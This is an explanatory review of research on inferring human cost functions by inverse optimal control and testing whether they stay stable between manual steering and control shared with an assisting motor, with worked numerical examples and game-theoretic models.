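# Do people's preferences and cost functions stay the same when an AI partner shares control of a task?

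## What would it mean for a person's objective to change when control is shared?

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time. Examples include a steering assistant that nudges the wheel while the driver holds it and an exoskeleton that adds force to a patient's step. Engineers often describe the person with a cost function, a formula that scores outcomes and effort, with lower scores being better. They predict the person's actions by finding the ones with the lowest score. Researchers developed this method mostly on manual control, where the person gets no active help from a machine. It is less clear whether a formula that fits someone working alone still fits once a machine does part of the task.

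In *Evaluating Human Behavior in Manual and Shared Control via Inverse Optimization*, Inga, Eitel and colleagues had 42 volunteers turn a steering wheel to keep a small square on a curving line that scrolled down a monitor. Each volunteer steered alone for four minutes and, for another four minutes, shared the wheel with a motor that steered towards the same line, but too weakly to follow it perfectly on its own. The researchers concluded that the cost function changes considerably between the two runs.

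The cost function for this task has two parts. At each instant, take the error *e*, the gap between the wheel's angle and the angle that the line calls for, square it, and multiply by a number *q*. Then take the torque *u* that the person applies, square it, and multiply by a number *r*. The total over the run is the cost:

J = Σ (q·e² + r·u²)

The weights *q* and *r* set how much error and effort count. With *q* at 4 and *r* at 1, one unit of error adds as much to the score as two units of torque. Doubling both weights doubles every score but doesn't change which actions score lowest, so only the ratio *q/r* affects behaviour.

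Researchers infer the volunteers' weights, such as *q*, from recorded movements. Control engineers call this inverse optimal control, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. The result is an effective objective, which is the cost function that best describes what a person does under given conditions, whether or not it is what they ultimately want.

### Ways of sharing control

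The motor on the wheel is an example of haptic guidance, in which the machine applies forces to the wheel, handle or limb that the person is moving. The wheel turns according to the sum of the person's torque and the motor's. The person feels the motor pull and can yield to it or resist it. Some surgical robots similarly use "virtual fixtures" that push the surgeon's hand back towards a safe path.

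Other systems combine commands in software. The person moves a joystick, the computer calculates its own command, and the device carries out a weighted average of the two, (1 − α) times the person's command plus α times the computer's. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), α = 0 means full human control and α = 1 means full machine control. With α at 0.5, if the person commands ten degrees left and the computer commands two, the device turns six degrees left. α is a simple measure of the assistance level, the share of the needed action that the machine supplies. Unless the designers add feedback, the person can tell how the commands are blended only by watching the device.

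A person and a machine can also take turns, which engineers call traded control. A robot might work alone until its confidence falls below a threshold and then hand over control, or it might watch someone begin a movement and finish it for them. In supervision, the machine does most of the work while the person sets intermediate goals or steps in with corrections. Many recent robots learn from those corrections. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), when the supervisor intervenes, the software blends the correction with the action predicted by the robot's own policy and uses the blended action as training data.

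Researchers disagree about what counts as shared control. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) require both parties to act within the same cycle of perception and action, which rules out taking turns. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues use the term more loosely in *Shared Control/Autonomy*. Among 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, they counted 32 that used input blending, 14 virtual fixtures, 14 supervisory control and 12 traded control. The stricter definition suits the steering task better because the person responds to the partner at every instant. Someone who takes over from a robot for ten seconds may behave much as they would alone, except that the robot's actions determine where they start. A writing assistant that proposes sentences for a writer to accept or edit is closer to turn-taking and supervision than to the steering task.

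### Five things that can change

Suppose the recordings show a volunteer applying half as much torque once the motor is on. At least five things could explain this, alone or together.

| What changes | At the steering wheel | Its place in the model | Change of objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The person now cuts the inside of each bend instead of following the line | The target from which the error *e* counts | Yes |
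| The weights | The person still aims for the line but minds effort more, relative to error | *q* and *r* | Yes |
| Beliefs about the partner | The person expects the motor to handle the next bend | The motor torque that the person reckons with | No |
| Skill or attention | The person has got used to the wheel, or is looking away | How close the person comes to the cheapest actions | No |
| The behaviour itself | The motor has already turned the wheel part of the way, so the bend calls for less torque | The person's torque *u* | No |

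Only the goal and the weights are part of the cost function. Beliefs affect which torque the person thinks will achieve a given result, and skill and attention affect how well they apply it. Behaviour is the output, and it usually changes when any of these changes. It can also change when none of them does, because a motor on the wheel changes the physical problem.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between wanting something new and learning something new. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until they learn that the left one is the winner. The person then prefers the left ticket, but they wanted a winning ticket all along. Strohmaier and Messerli call the preference for the left ticket derived and the preference for winning fundamental. A driver who eases off because they expect the motor to take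 the bend has likewise changed only a derived preference.

False beliefs have the same effect as new beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) shows that actions that look like poor choices can be close to the best available, given how the person thinks the system responds. Its method first estimates those beliefs from tasks where the goal is known, then uses them to infer the person's goal in tasks where it is unknown.

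The rows of the table can overlap. A tired arm makes each unit of torque more unpleasant, which could count as a higher *r* or as a loss of ability. Paying attention also takes effort, so a volunteer who looks away may be minimising an unchanged cost function that includes mental effort. Whether a goal has changed also depends on the level of description. Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine Symbiosis*, describe a decision level that sets the targets which person and machine then pursue through the wheel. A driver who starts cutting corners has changed the target at the wheel, perhaps because of an unchanged wish to get home early. Strohmaier and Messerli count a preference as fundamental only if it doesn't depend on another preference, and hardly any steering weight would meet that standard. A steering experiment can still test whether the effective objective changes at the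 level of the task.

### What counts as a stable objective

A person's objective is stable across manual and shared control if one set of weights, applied to one goal, explains their behaviour in both conditions once the model includes the partner's actions and the person's beliefs about them. To check this in the steering task, a researcher sets the model's motor torque to zero for the manual run and finds the ratio *q/r* whose optimal actions best match the recording. For the shared run, the researcher enters the motor torque the person expected and checks whether the same ratio still fits. If one ratio fits both runs about as well as a separate ratio for each, the objective was stable, even if the torque recordings look very different.

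A drop in torque is therefore no evidence of a changed objective. But if someone knows the motor is helping and still pushes exactly as hard as they did alone, they are getting more accuracy than they were willing to work for without it. In this simple model, that means their objective has changed, because *q/r* has gone up.

A person can also have a preference that can't be measured under manual control. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) allows the person's cost function to include a weight on the machine's input as well as on their own. When the machine is off, its input term is zero, so the weight can't be estimated from manual data. For example, a driver who hates a wheel that pushes back may have hated it all along. If so, their objective is stable under the definition above, even though a cost function fitted only to the manual run would miss part of it.

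The definition does not limit which beliefs a researcher may attribute to the volunteer, and with the right assumed beliefs, almost any set of weights can fit the volunteer's behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that the same behaviour usually fits many combinations of an objective and a way of deciding, and that choosing the simplest combination does not generally identify the true one. A claim that the objective stayed the same therefore needs separate evidence of what people expected. Experimenters can get some of this evidence by asking participants, controlling what they know about the motor, or letting them practise until they can predict its behaviour.

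### Why a preference learner needs to know which one changed

Preference learning estimates what a person wants from their demonstrations, corrections, interventions or choices. One reason to estimate an objective rather than copy behaviour is that an objective can predict behaviour in conditions not yet observed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for economists to predict the effect of a cut from past changes. They instead estimated what buyers wanted under the high tax and calculated what the same buyers would do under lower ones. The calculation works only if changing the tax changes buyers' circumstances but not what they want. An engineer who fits a cost function to manual driving and then designs a steering assistant around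 it similarly assumes that the assistant will not change what the driver wants.

If the motor's controller is trying to learn from the volunteer whose torque has halved, the right response depends on why the torque fell. If the volunteer's goal has moved, the motor should steer towards the new target. If they now mind effort more, it should perhaps take on more of the work. If they wrongly expect the motor to handle the next bend, neither response helps, and it should instead signal that no help is coming. A volunteer who has stopped watching the line may need less assistance, so that they start watching again. If they are pushing less because the bend needs less, the controller has nothing to correct. A controller that treats every change in behaviour as a change in what the volunteer wants will, in most of these cases, revise an estimate that was right. It is then trying to estimate a quantity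 that changes, or seems to change, because of its own behaviour.

The same confusion can arise when people judge a machine without ever touching its controls. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of behaviour and a system trains on their choices. They describe a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. A person who believes that the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives less well than that, training it on the person's honest answer may cause it to fall off the cliff. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed the preferences people reported by changing what they believed about the system's abilities. Reported preferences can therefore change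 even when people care just as much about arriving safely.

If the weights in a person's cost function do change in response to the machine, the designer faces a circular problem, which Varga compares to the chicken and the egg. The right cost function for the machine depends on the person's, which changes with the machine's. Varga proposes re-estimating both continually while the person and machine work together. This makes sense if the weights change, but if only the person's beliefs have changed, the procedure would be trying to estimate a change in the weights that didn't happen.

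### The view that there is no fixed objective

The discussion so far assumes that people come to a task with existing weights, which a partner then changes or leaves alone. Many psychologists doubt this. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often form a preference while answering the question meant to reveal it.

Some of his evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered players pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and the long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79. Players chose the two about equally often. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets the same way, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then named a higher selling price for the long shot. Similarly, a person might have no settled preference about how to steer, and might form one when steering alone and a different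 one when steering with a motor.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply a strong version of this view to AI in *Constructive Alignment*. They hold that momentary wants, practical goals, personal commitments and values all form and change through interaction, including with machines, and that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases mathematically, letting the AI's actions change the function the person uses to judge results. On this view, a designer cannot simply aim to leave the person's objective unchanged, but has to ask which influences on it are acceptable.

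Other papers take milder positions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that people construct their preferences but holds that they do so out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are still evidence about these. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place people's answers on a scale from no real opinion, through preferences made up on the spot, to settled ones. How settled a preference is probably also depends a good deal on the task. Slovic reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A steering task offers plenty of repetition and constant feedback, though usually no penalty, so the weights in a person's cost function for steering may well be more settled than the price they would put on an unfamiliar bet.

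Ghafouri and colleagues list stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference. Steering experiments could check for this by having the same person do the manual run twice. If *q/r* differs as much between the two manual runs as between manual and shared control, there is no reason to attribute the latter difference to the motor.

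## How is a cost function inferred from what a person does?

Researchers can't measure a ratio of weights such as *q/r* directly, so they infer it from recorded behaviour. In *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method*, Inga, Köpf and colleagues did this for five people steering alone, before the experiment with 42 volunteers. Each person played freely with the wheel for two minutes and then followed a line on a monitor for 90 seconds.

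### From a recording to a set of weights

The researcher begins by choosing features, the quantities that the cost function may contain. Inga and colleagues chose the squared error, the squared speed of the wheel and the squared torque:

J = Σ (θ₁·e² + θ₂·v² + θ₃·u²)

This is the cost function from the previous section with one more term. The weights θ₁ and θ₃ are *q* and *r*, and the new weight, θ₂, sets how much the person minds turning the wheel fast. The researcher also needs a model of the dynamics, meaning how the wheel moves under a given torque. Here the model was an equation containing the wheel's inertia, spring and damping.

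Real people are never perfectly optimal, so the method also needs a rule for how far they stray. The usual one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It gives every trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of actions and the positions they lead to, a probability that depends on its cost:

p(trajectory) = exp(−J) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−J) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely. Many probability rules would reproduce the average features of a recording, such as its average squared error. Of these, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

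Ziebart and colleagues tested the rule on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips and predicted the rest. The predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. A later version conditions each action only on what has happened so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this version as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

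Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recording most probable, and the obstacle is Z. The steering run lasted 90 seconds at 40 samples a second, so it contains 3,600 torque values, and Z covers every possible sequence of them. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, got round this by considering only small changes to the recorded actions. Close to the recording, they replaced the cost with a simple bowl that has the same slope and curvature, for which Z has an exact formula. The log probability of the recording is then

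log p ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − constant

The gradient *g* lists how fast the total cost changes as each torque value changes. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the cost curves around the recorded actions. Together they give ½ gᵀH⁻¹g, which is how far the cost of the recorded actions is above the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the cost around them. If the recorded actions were optimal, this term is zero.

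That term alone can't determine the weights. If every weight is zero, all actions cost the same, so any recording is optimal. The term with det H rules out this answer because it falls without limit as the weights shrink to zero. It is larger when the cost rises more steeply around the recorded actions, so it favours weights that make those actions clearly better than nearby alternatives.

Because the method compares what a person does only with nearby alternatives, the person doesn't have to be optimal overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route. The turns still contain information about the driver's cost function.

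Suppose a person is making a steering correction in which the wheel starts one unit away from the line and each unit of torque removes one unit of error. The cost of a torque *u* is then q(1 − u)² + r·u², and the torque that minimizes it is q/(q + r). If the person makes the correction three times, with torques of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the most probable weights are *q* = 60 and *r* = 15. If the torques are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the most probable weights are *q* = 15 and *r* = 3.75. The ratio *q*/*r* is 4 in both cases because the average torque is the same, but the second pair of weights is a quarter of the size because the torques are twice as spread out.

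### Different weights, same behaviour

The example shows why researchers report ratios of weights. In the maximum-entropy model, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes only how closely the person keeps to the lowest-cost actions, so the absolute size of the weights measures the person's consistency, not what they want. Inga and colleagues divided each person's weights by that person's weight on torque. The resulting error weights were 28.8, 24.3 and 22.9 for three people, and 14.7 and 14.2 for the other two.

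There were no true weights to compare these with, so the researchers computed the optimal steering for each set of weights and measured how far it was from each of the five recordings, averaging the errors in angle, speed and torque. For person 1, whose error weight was 28.8, the average error was 0.128 with their own weights and 0.180 with those of person 2, whose error weight was 14.2. A twofold difference in the ratio is therefore visible in behaviour, though smaller differences may not be. The weights of person 3, whose error weight was 24.3, matched person 1's recording very slightly better than person 1's own did. Only two of the five recordings were closest to the steering computed from that person's own weights.

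More data would help with noise, but some ambiguities remain even in a perfect recording. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control with local linearization for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) traces the inverse problem in control engineering to a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman on linear systems with quadratic costs. Even in that simple setting, different costs can lead to identical behaviour. Suppose the steering cost gains a penalty whenever the squared error grows and an equal reward whenever it shrinks. Over a whole run, these add up to the difference between the squared error at the end and at the start. If the run always starts at the same point and ends on the line, that difference is constant. Someone minimising the new cost therefore steers exactly as before, although the formula now appears to describe a person who strongly dislikes moving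 away from the line.

Computer scientists use the same fact in reward shaping, where they add such payments to speed up a machine's learning without changing which behaviour is best. Someone trying to infer a cost therefore cannot tell from the recording whether the payments are there. The three features in the steering study cannot represent them, so the study excludes them by assumption.

Features can also overlap. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, simulated a two-jointed arm reaching for a target under known weights, added noise to the movement, and tried to recover the weights. At some noise levels, the recovered movement was close to the true one but the weights were wrong. The researchers attribute this to related features, such as joint speed and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). Shifting weight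 from one feature to the other barely alters the movement, so a little noise can change how the method divides the weight between them.

### Preferences and mistakes

The formula exp(−J) assumes that people's mistakes are random and that mistakes that raise J a lot are rarer than those that raise it a little. If someone errs in a systematic way, for example by always reacting late, the method may account for the lateness by changing the weights. Inga and colleagues interpreted the weights as a sign of ability and concluded that the three people with high error weights were more skilled at the task. Within the model, though, a high error weight means that someone cares more about error relative to effort, and the recordings fit either interpretation.

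Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that very different combinations of an objective and a way of deciding can fit the same behaviour. A person who wants a low J and always picks the best action behaves exactly like a person who wants a high J and always picks the worst action for that goal. The second description is hardly longer than the first, so a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. They conclude that an observer has to assume something about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

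Volunteers in a steering experiment are told to follow a line, and they presumably don't miss it on purpose. But it is unclear how much of a large error comes from low motivation and how much from physical limits such as slow reactions or a tired arm. This matters for shared control because a motor that makes steering easier could change either the motivation or the limits.

### When the model is wrong

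If a cost function leaves out a feature that affects behavior, fitting it attributes that feature's effect to the features that are included. Suppose a driver dislikes turning the wheel fast and therefore corrects errors slowly. If the cost function has no term for steering speed, the slow corrections will most likely be fitted with a high weight on torque, which makes the driver appear to mind effort more than they do.

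Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose a way to check whether the chosen features can explain a recorded movement. They measure the distance between that movement and the closest one that would be optimal under some weighting of the features. If the distance is large, no weighting explains the movement well, and the researcher needs different features. A small distance is weaker evidence that the features are right, since the wrong features might also be flexible enough to reproduce the movement. The same analysis shows that a range of weights may fit even an exactly optimal movement.

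Errors in the model of the dynamics can distort the inferred cost function just as much. In the single-correction example, suppose the wheel is stiffer than the researcher thinks, so each unit of torque removes only 0.8 units of error. A person whose true ratio is 4 will then apply a torque of about 0.9. A researcher who believes that each unit of torque removes a full unit of error will infer a ratio of 8.9, which more than doubles the person's apparent concern for accuracy. Leaving the torque of a partner's motor out of the model is the same kind of error.

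The steering study had this risk because it had no torque sensor. Inga and colleagues measured the wheel's angle and calculated the torque from the equation for the wheel, so any mistake in that equation would also have altered their measure of effort. They also left the mechanics of the arm out of the model, so the torque it predicted jumped whenever the line jumped, although a real arm can't change its torque instantly.

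The accuracy of the inferred cost function also depends on what the method assumes about noise. Straub and colleagues simulated 50 reaching movements for each of 100 sets of known parameters. The simulated person had only noisy information about the arm's position. A method that modelled this noise recovered the parameters with a median error of 11%, compared with 93% for a standard maximum-entropy method that assumed the person saw the position exactly. Part of this gap comes from the standard method's poor estimates of the noise levels, which were among the parameters, so the gap overstates the effect on the cost weights alone.

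### Weights that vary when people act alone

All the methods so far give a person one set of weights for the whole task. Several studies of unassisted movement suggest this is too simple.

In *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) recorded 22 people making standing jumps onto a mat and analysed the data from 21 of them. Each person made 36 jumps, divided equally among targets at 55%, 70% and 85% of their longest jump. They slid a 0.2-second window along each jump and inferred the weights on 17 features separately in each window. During takeoff, the largest weights were on the height of the body's centre of mass and on its forward speed relative to the toes. During flight, the largest weight was on the forward speed of the toes, and after landing the height of the centre of mass became important again. The weight on that height also depended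 on the target's distance at both takeoff and landing.

It is hard to know how much of this variation came from the jumpers. Westermann and colleagues used the inverse Karush–Kuhn–Tucker method, named after the mathematical conditions for an optimum. It finds weights that bring the gradient as close to zero as possible, and it doesn't model noise. In the 2024 paper, Bečanović and colleagues cite evidence that noise of 0.1 degrees in the joint angles is enough to produce large errors in the weights. They add that researchers who use the method rarely compare the movement predicted from their weights with the recorded one. The jumping study reports no such comparison.

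The inferred weights also depended on how the researchers scaled features with different units. They divided each feature by its range during the flight phase. When they used the range over the whole jump instead, one feature usually received nearly all the weight. Jumpers also cannot alter the path of their centre of mass while in the air, so some of the change between takeoff and flight may come from this physical constraint.

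The evidence from reaching is better. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) used recordings of two seated people pointing at a vertical bar, with 20 trials from each of five starting postures. They described each reach with seven features, including joint acceleration, joint torque and the energy used. For each posture, they fitted the weights on these features to ten of the first person's trials, either holding the weights constant or letting them change between six or eight equal segments of the reach. They then computed the movement that the weights predicted and compared its joint angles with the recorded ones.

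| Average error in joint angles (degrees) | Constant weights | Six segments | Eight segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, trials used for fitting | 10.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| First person, other trials | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Second person | 11.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

With eight segments, the model has 56 weights to adjust instead of seven, so its closer fit to the first set of trials was expected. The improvement on the other trials is stronger evidence for using segments, because the extra weights were not fitted to those trials. Going from six segments to eight brought no improvement for the second person, which suggests that a few segments are enough.

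It is less certain how much varying the weights helps. From one of the postures, constant weights predicted the new trials about as well as varying ones. From another, constant weights had a larger error on the trials used for fitting (13.3 degrees) than on the new ones (7.6). A few unusual trials could explain this. The search could also have stopped before finding the best constant weights, which would exaggerate the advantage of varying them.

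In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 15 people. When they fitted varying weights to each person and posture separately, the average error was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for constant weights published by other researchers for the same recordings. They also fitted one set of varying weights to everyone and every posture, which they reported cut the error by about 27%. That reduction is based on an overall error of 11.2 degrees, but the paper gives exactly the same figure for weights fitted to each person. The errors listed for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, which makes the reduction closer to 20%. In both comparisons, the constant weights came from a different fitting method, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of letting weights vary. The 2025 study isolates that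 effect, but with only two people.

The weights in the 2026 study followed a regular pattern, with the weight on joint acceleration high at the start and end of a reach and lower in the middle, both for individuals and for the group. Mehrdad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared cost function whose weights change in the same way during each reach. If they are right, a person's objective could be stable from one reach to the next even though no single set of weights describes it.

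A missing feature could produce the same pattern. People slow down near a target to hit it accurately, but none of the seven features measures accuracy. The rising weight on acceleration towards the end may therefore reflect a concern with accuracy that was present throughout the movement. Under either explanation, the fitted weights depend on which part of the movement the researcher analyses. In shared control, a motor that lengthens or shortens a phase could change the average weights without changing what the person wants.

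### What a sound comparison has to control

Each person's unassisted baseline is a range of values that depends on the task, the phase of the movement and the method of analysis. Repeating the manual run shows how wide that range is. The order of the runs also matters, because people improve with practice. In the jumping study, the share of perfect landings rose from 56% in the first set of jumps to 66% in the second. If everyone steers alone first, the effects of practice and fatigue can't be separated from the effect of the motor, so half the volunteers should start with the motor.

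People need to follow the same line under manual and shared control, and the analysis needs to use the same features, scale them the same way, and compare the same parts of the movement. It also helps to fit the weights to part of each run and test how well they predict the rest, because a cost function that predicts manual steering poorly is not a reliable baseline for comparison.

Simulation can also test whether the method itself makes the weights appear to change. A researcher can create artificial volunteers whose weights never change, have them steer with and without the motor, add realistic noise, and analyse the results exactly like the real recordings. Any difference in the fitted weights between the two conditions then comes from the method. A difference in the real recordings would be evidence that the motor changed the person's effective objective only if it were clearly larger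 than the simulated difference and larger than the difference between two manual runs.

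## How can an unchanged objective look changed once a partner acts?

A person who pushes less when a motor helps may want exactly what they wanted before. Adding a machine to the single steering correction from the previous section shows how badly an analyst can misread this. The wheel now starts at a distance *e* from the line, and the person's torque removes uH of this error while the machine's removes uA. The person minimises

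J = q(e − uH − uA)² + r·uH²

Suppose the machine always removes a fixed share of the error, so that uA = a·e, where *a* is the assistance level. The person's best response, the action that minimises their own cost given what they expect the partner to do, is then

uH = [q/(q + r)] · (1 − a) · e

With *q* at 4 and *r* at 1, a person steering alone supplies 0.8e and leaves an error of 0.2e. With *a* at 0.5 and the same *q* and *r*, the person supplies 0.4e and leaves an error of 0.1e, so both their effort and the remaining error are halved.

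Now suppose an analyst records the 0.4e and does not know about the machine. With *r* at 1, someone steering alone would supply 0.4e only if *q* were 0.67. The analyst concludes that the person's concern for accuracy has fallen to a sixth of what it was. Other assistance levels give other wrong answers:

| Assistance level *a* | Person's torque | Error left | *q* inferred without the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
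| 0 | 0.80e | 0.20e | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.60e | 0.15e | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.40e | 0.10e | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.20e | 0.05e | 0.25 |

The inferred weight falls smoothly as assistance rises, as a researcher would expect if help made people care less. A researcher who sees this trend could therefore still be mistaking an unchanged objective for a changed one.

At the minimum of J, the person's torque divided by the error left after both partners have acted equals *q*/*r*, which is 4 in every row of the table. An analyst can therefore recover *q*/*r* from the torque and the remaining error without knowing *a*. This fails when the machine removes the whole error, because the person then supplies no torque and any value of *q*/*r* fits the data.

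### Misjudging the machine

The ratio gives the right answer only if the person knows how much help is coming. Suppose the machine supplies 0.5e of correction but the person expects 0.4e. The person then corrects 0.8 of the 0.6e they expect to be left, which is 0.48e. Together they remove 0.98e and leave 0.02e. An analyst who accounts for the machine's help, but assumes the person predicted it correctly, divides 0.48 by 0.02 and infers a *q* of 24.

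If the person expects 0.6 instead, they apply 0.32e and leave 0.18e, and the inferred *q* is 1.8. The person's true weight is 4 in both cases. Underestimating the partner by 0.1 multiplies the inferred weight by six, while overestimating it by 0.1 roughly halves the inferred weight, because the calculation divides by the leftover error. Raising the torque slightly, from 0.40e to 0.48e, cuts that error to a fifth of its size.

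Someone who expects even less help may overshoot. If they expect the machine to supply 0.3 of the correction, they apply 0.56e. The machine actually supplies half, so the wheel goes past the line by 0.06e. No positive *q* makes 0.56e the best action against that machine, so the analyst might decide that the person is irrational or is aiming for a different line.

In this model, the person acts once and cannot see the result, but real steering gives continuous visual feedback. The person who expected a share of 0.4 thought that an error of 0.12e would remain. They see only 0.02e and can ease off at once, so the distortion in a real recording should be smaller than in the example. They can also learn from the difference. If they close half the gap between the expected and actual share after each correction, the inferred *q* falls from 24 to 7.3, then 5.3, then 4.6. An analyst could easily mistake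 this learning about the motor for a loss of interest in the task, especially in data from the first minutes with an unfamiliar assistant.

### Partners who respond to each other

Unlike the machine in the example, many assistants adjust to the person's actions, so the person's best action depends on how they expect the assistant to react. In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, Na and Cole worked out the possible interactions for a car with active front steering, which can add to the driver's steering angle to avoid an obstacle. The driver and the controller may have different target paths, so they may steer against each other.

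In their models the driver looks ahead along the road, predicts where the car will go, and chooses the steering that minimises a weighted sum of path errors and steering effort. The car moves according to

x(k + 1) = A·x(k) + B₁·δ₁(k) + B₂·δ₂(k)

Here *x* describes the car's position and motion at time step *k*, δ₁ is the driver's steering angle, δ₂ is the controller's, and A, B₁ and B₂ are fixed matrices that describe the car. The models differ in how the driver treats the last term.

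A driver who treats the partner as a disturbance leaves the term out and plans as if driving alone. They correct for the partner's actions only after those actions have moved the car, as they would for a gust of wind.

In the second model, the driver includes the controller's steering in the prediction. The driver's best steering then depends on the controller's, and vice versa. Solving for both together gives a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

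The third model, the Stackelberg game, has a leader and a follower. Na and Cole make the driver the leader. A driver who knows the system well can predict how the controller will respond to any steering angle and choose the angle that gives the best result after that response. The roles can also be reversed, so that the machine chooses its action by predicting how the person will respond.

Na and Cole point out that the driver's cost function is the same in all three models, which differ only in how far the driver takes the controller into account. They also describe a fourth, cooperative model in which the driver minimises the controller's path error as well as their own. This changes the cost function, so a driver who comes to share the controller's target has changed their objective under the definition used here.

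The single correction shows how much the choice of model matters. If the machine has its own cost function, with equal weights on the remaining error and its own torque, its best response is to remove half of whatever error the person leaves. The person still has *q* at 4 and *r* at 1.

| How the person takes the machine into account | Person's torque | Machine's torque | Error left | *q* inferred by assuming a Nash equilibrium |
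|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.80e | 0.10e | 0.10e | 8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.67e | 0.17e | 0.17e | 4 |
| Follows a machine that leads | 0.77e | 0.04e | 0.19e | 4 |
| Leads | 0.50e | 0.25e | 0.25e | 2 |

The leader pushes least because they know that the machine will remove half of any error they leave. This lowers their total cost to 0.50e², from 0.56e² at the Nash equilibrium. But an analyst who assumes a Nash equilibrium will conclude that the leader cares half as much about accuracy as they really do. In general, if the machine removes a share *m* of the error the person leaves, the analyst will estimate the leader's true accuracy weight, q, as q(1 − m). The estimate falls as the machine becomes more helpful, even though the analyst has included the machine in the model and the person predicts its response perfectly.

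Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019) extend the maximum-entropy method to several players in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They state formally that to infer each player's cost, the researcher has to know which kind of solution the players reached. They derive separate procedures for a cooperative solution and for two versions of the Nash equilibrium. In the open-loop version, each player commits to a sequence of actions in advance, and in the feedback version, each follows a rule that responds to the current state. This requirement adds to the limits on identifiability that apply to a person working alone.

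### How well the models fit people

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks in which players competed for control while trying to limit their effort. Pairs of players mostly ended up at the Nash equilibrium, but when one person played both sides, one with each hand, they found the cooperative solution. This fits the idea that the outcome depends on both the mechanics of the shared task and whether the two hands serve one objective or two.

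The steering evidence is closer to the question but weaker. Inga, who led the steering studies described earlier, also had 52 people work in pairs at two steering wheels, which were coupled by motors so that they turned together. *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*, Inga Charaja's dissertation, describes the experiment in detail. A curtain separated the partners, who were asked not to talk but knew they had a partner. After about a minute of practice, they followed a target that jumped between fixed angles. The analysis used four seconds of these jumps and gave each person a cost function with weights on angle error, wheel speed and torque.

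A game model, in which each partner minimises their own cost, reproduced the recorded movements slightly better than a model that treated the partner as a disturbance, and the difference was statistically significant. Both partners were human, though, and a person may well form different expectations of a motor than of a stranger behind a curtain.

The fits also had trouble separating the partners' efforts. The wheel responds to the sum of the two torques, so a model can get the movement right while crediting the effort to the wrong partner. For one pair, a maximum-entropy method missed the first person's torque and overestimated the second person's, yet its predicted wheel movement matched that of the most accurate method. In another pair, one person pushed away from the target for about a second and the other had to compensate, which no model of two rational partners, including the game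 model, would predict. Inga Charaja also questioned the assumption that the coupling was perfectly rigid, and found the model of the apparatus too inaccurate for reliable conclusions about how people cooperate by touch. The game model's small advantage is therefore weak evidence that people anticipate their partners.

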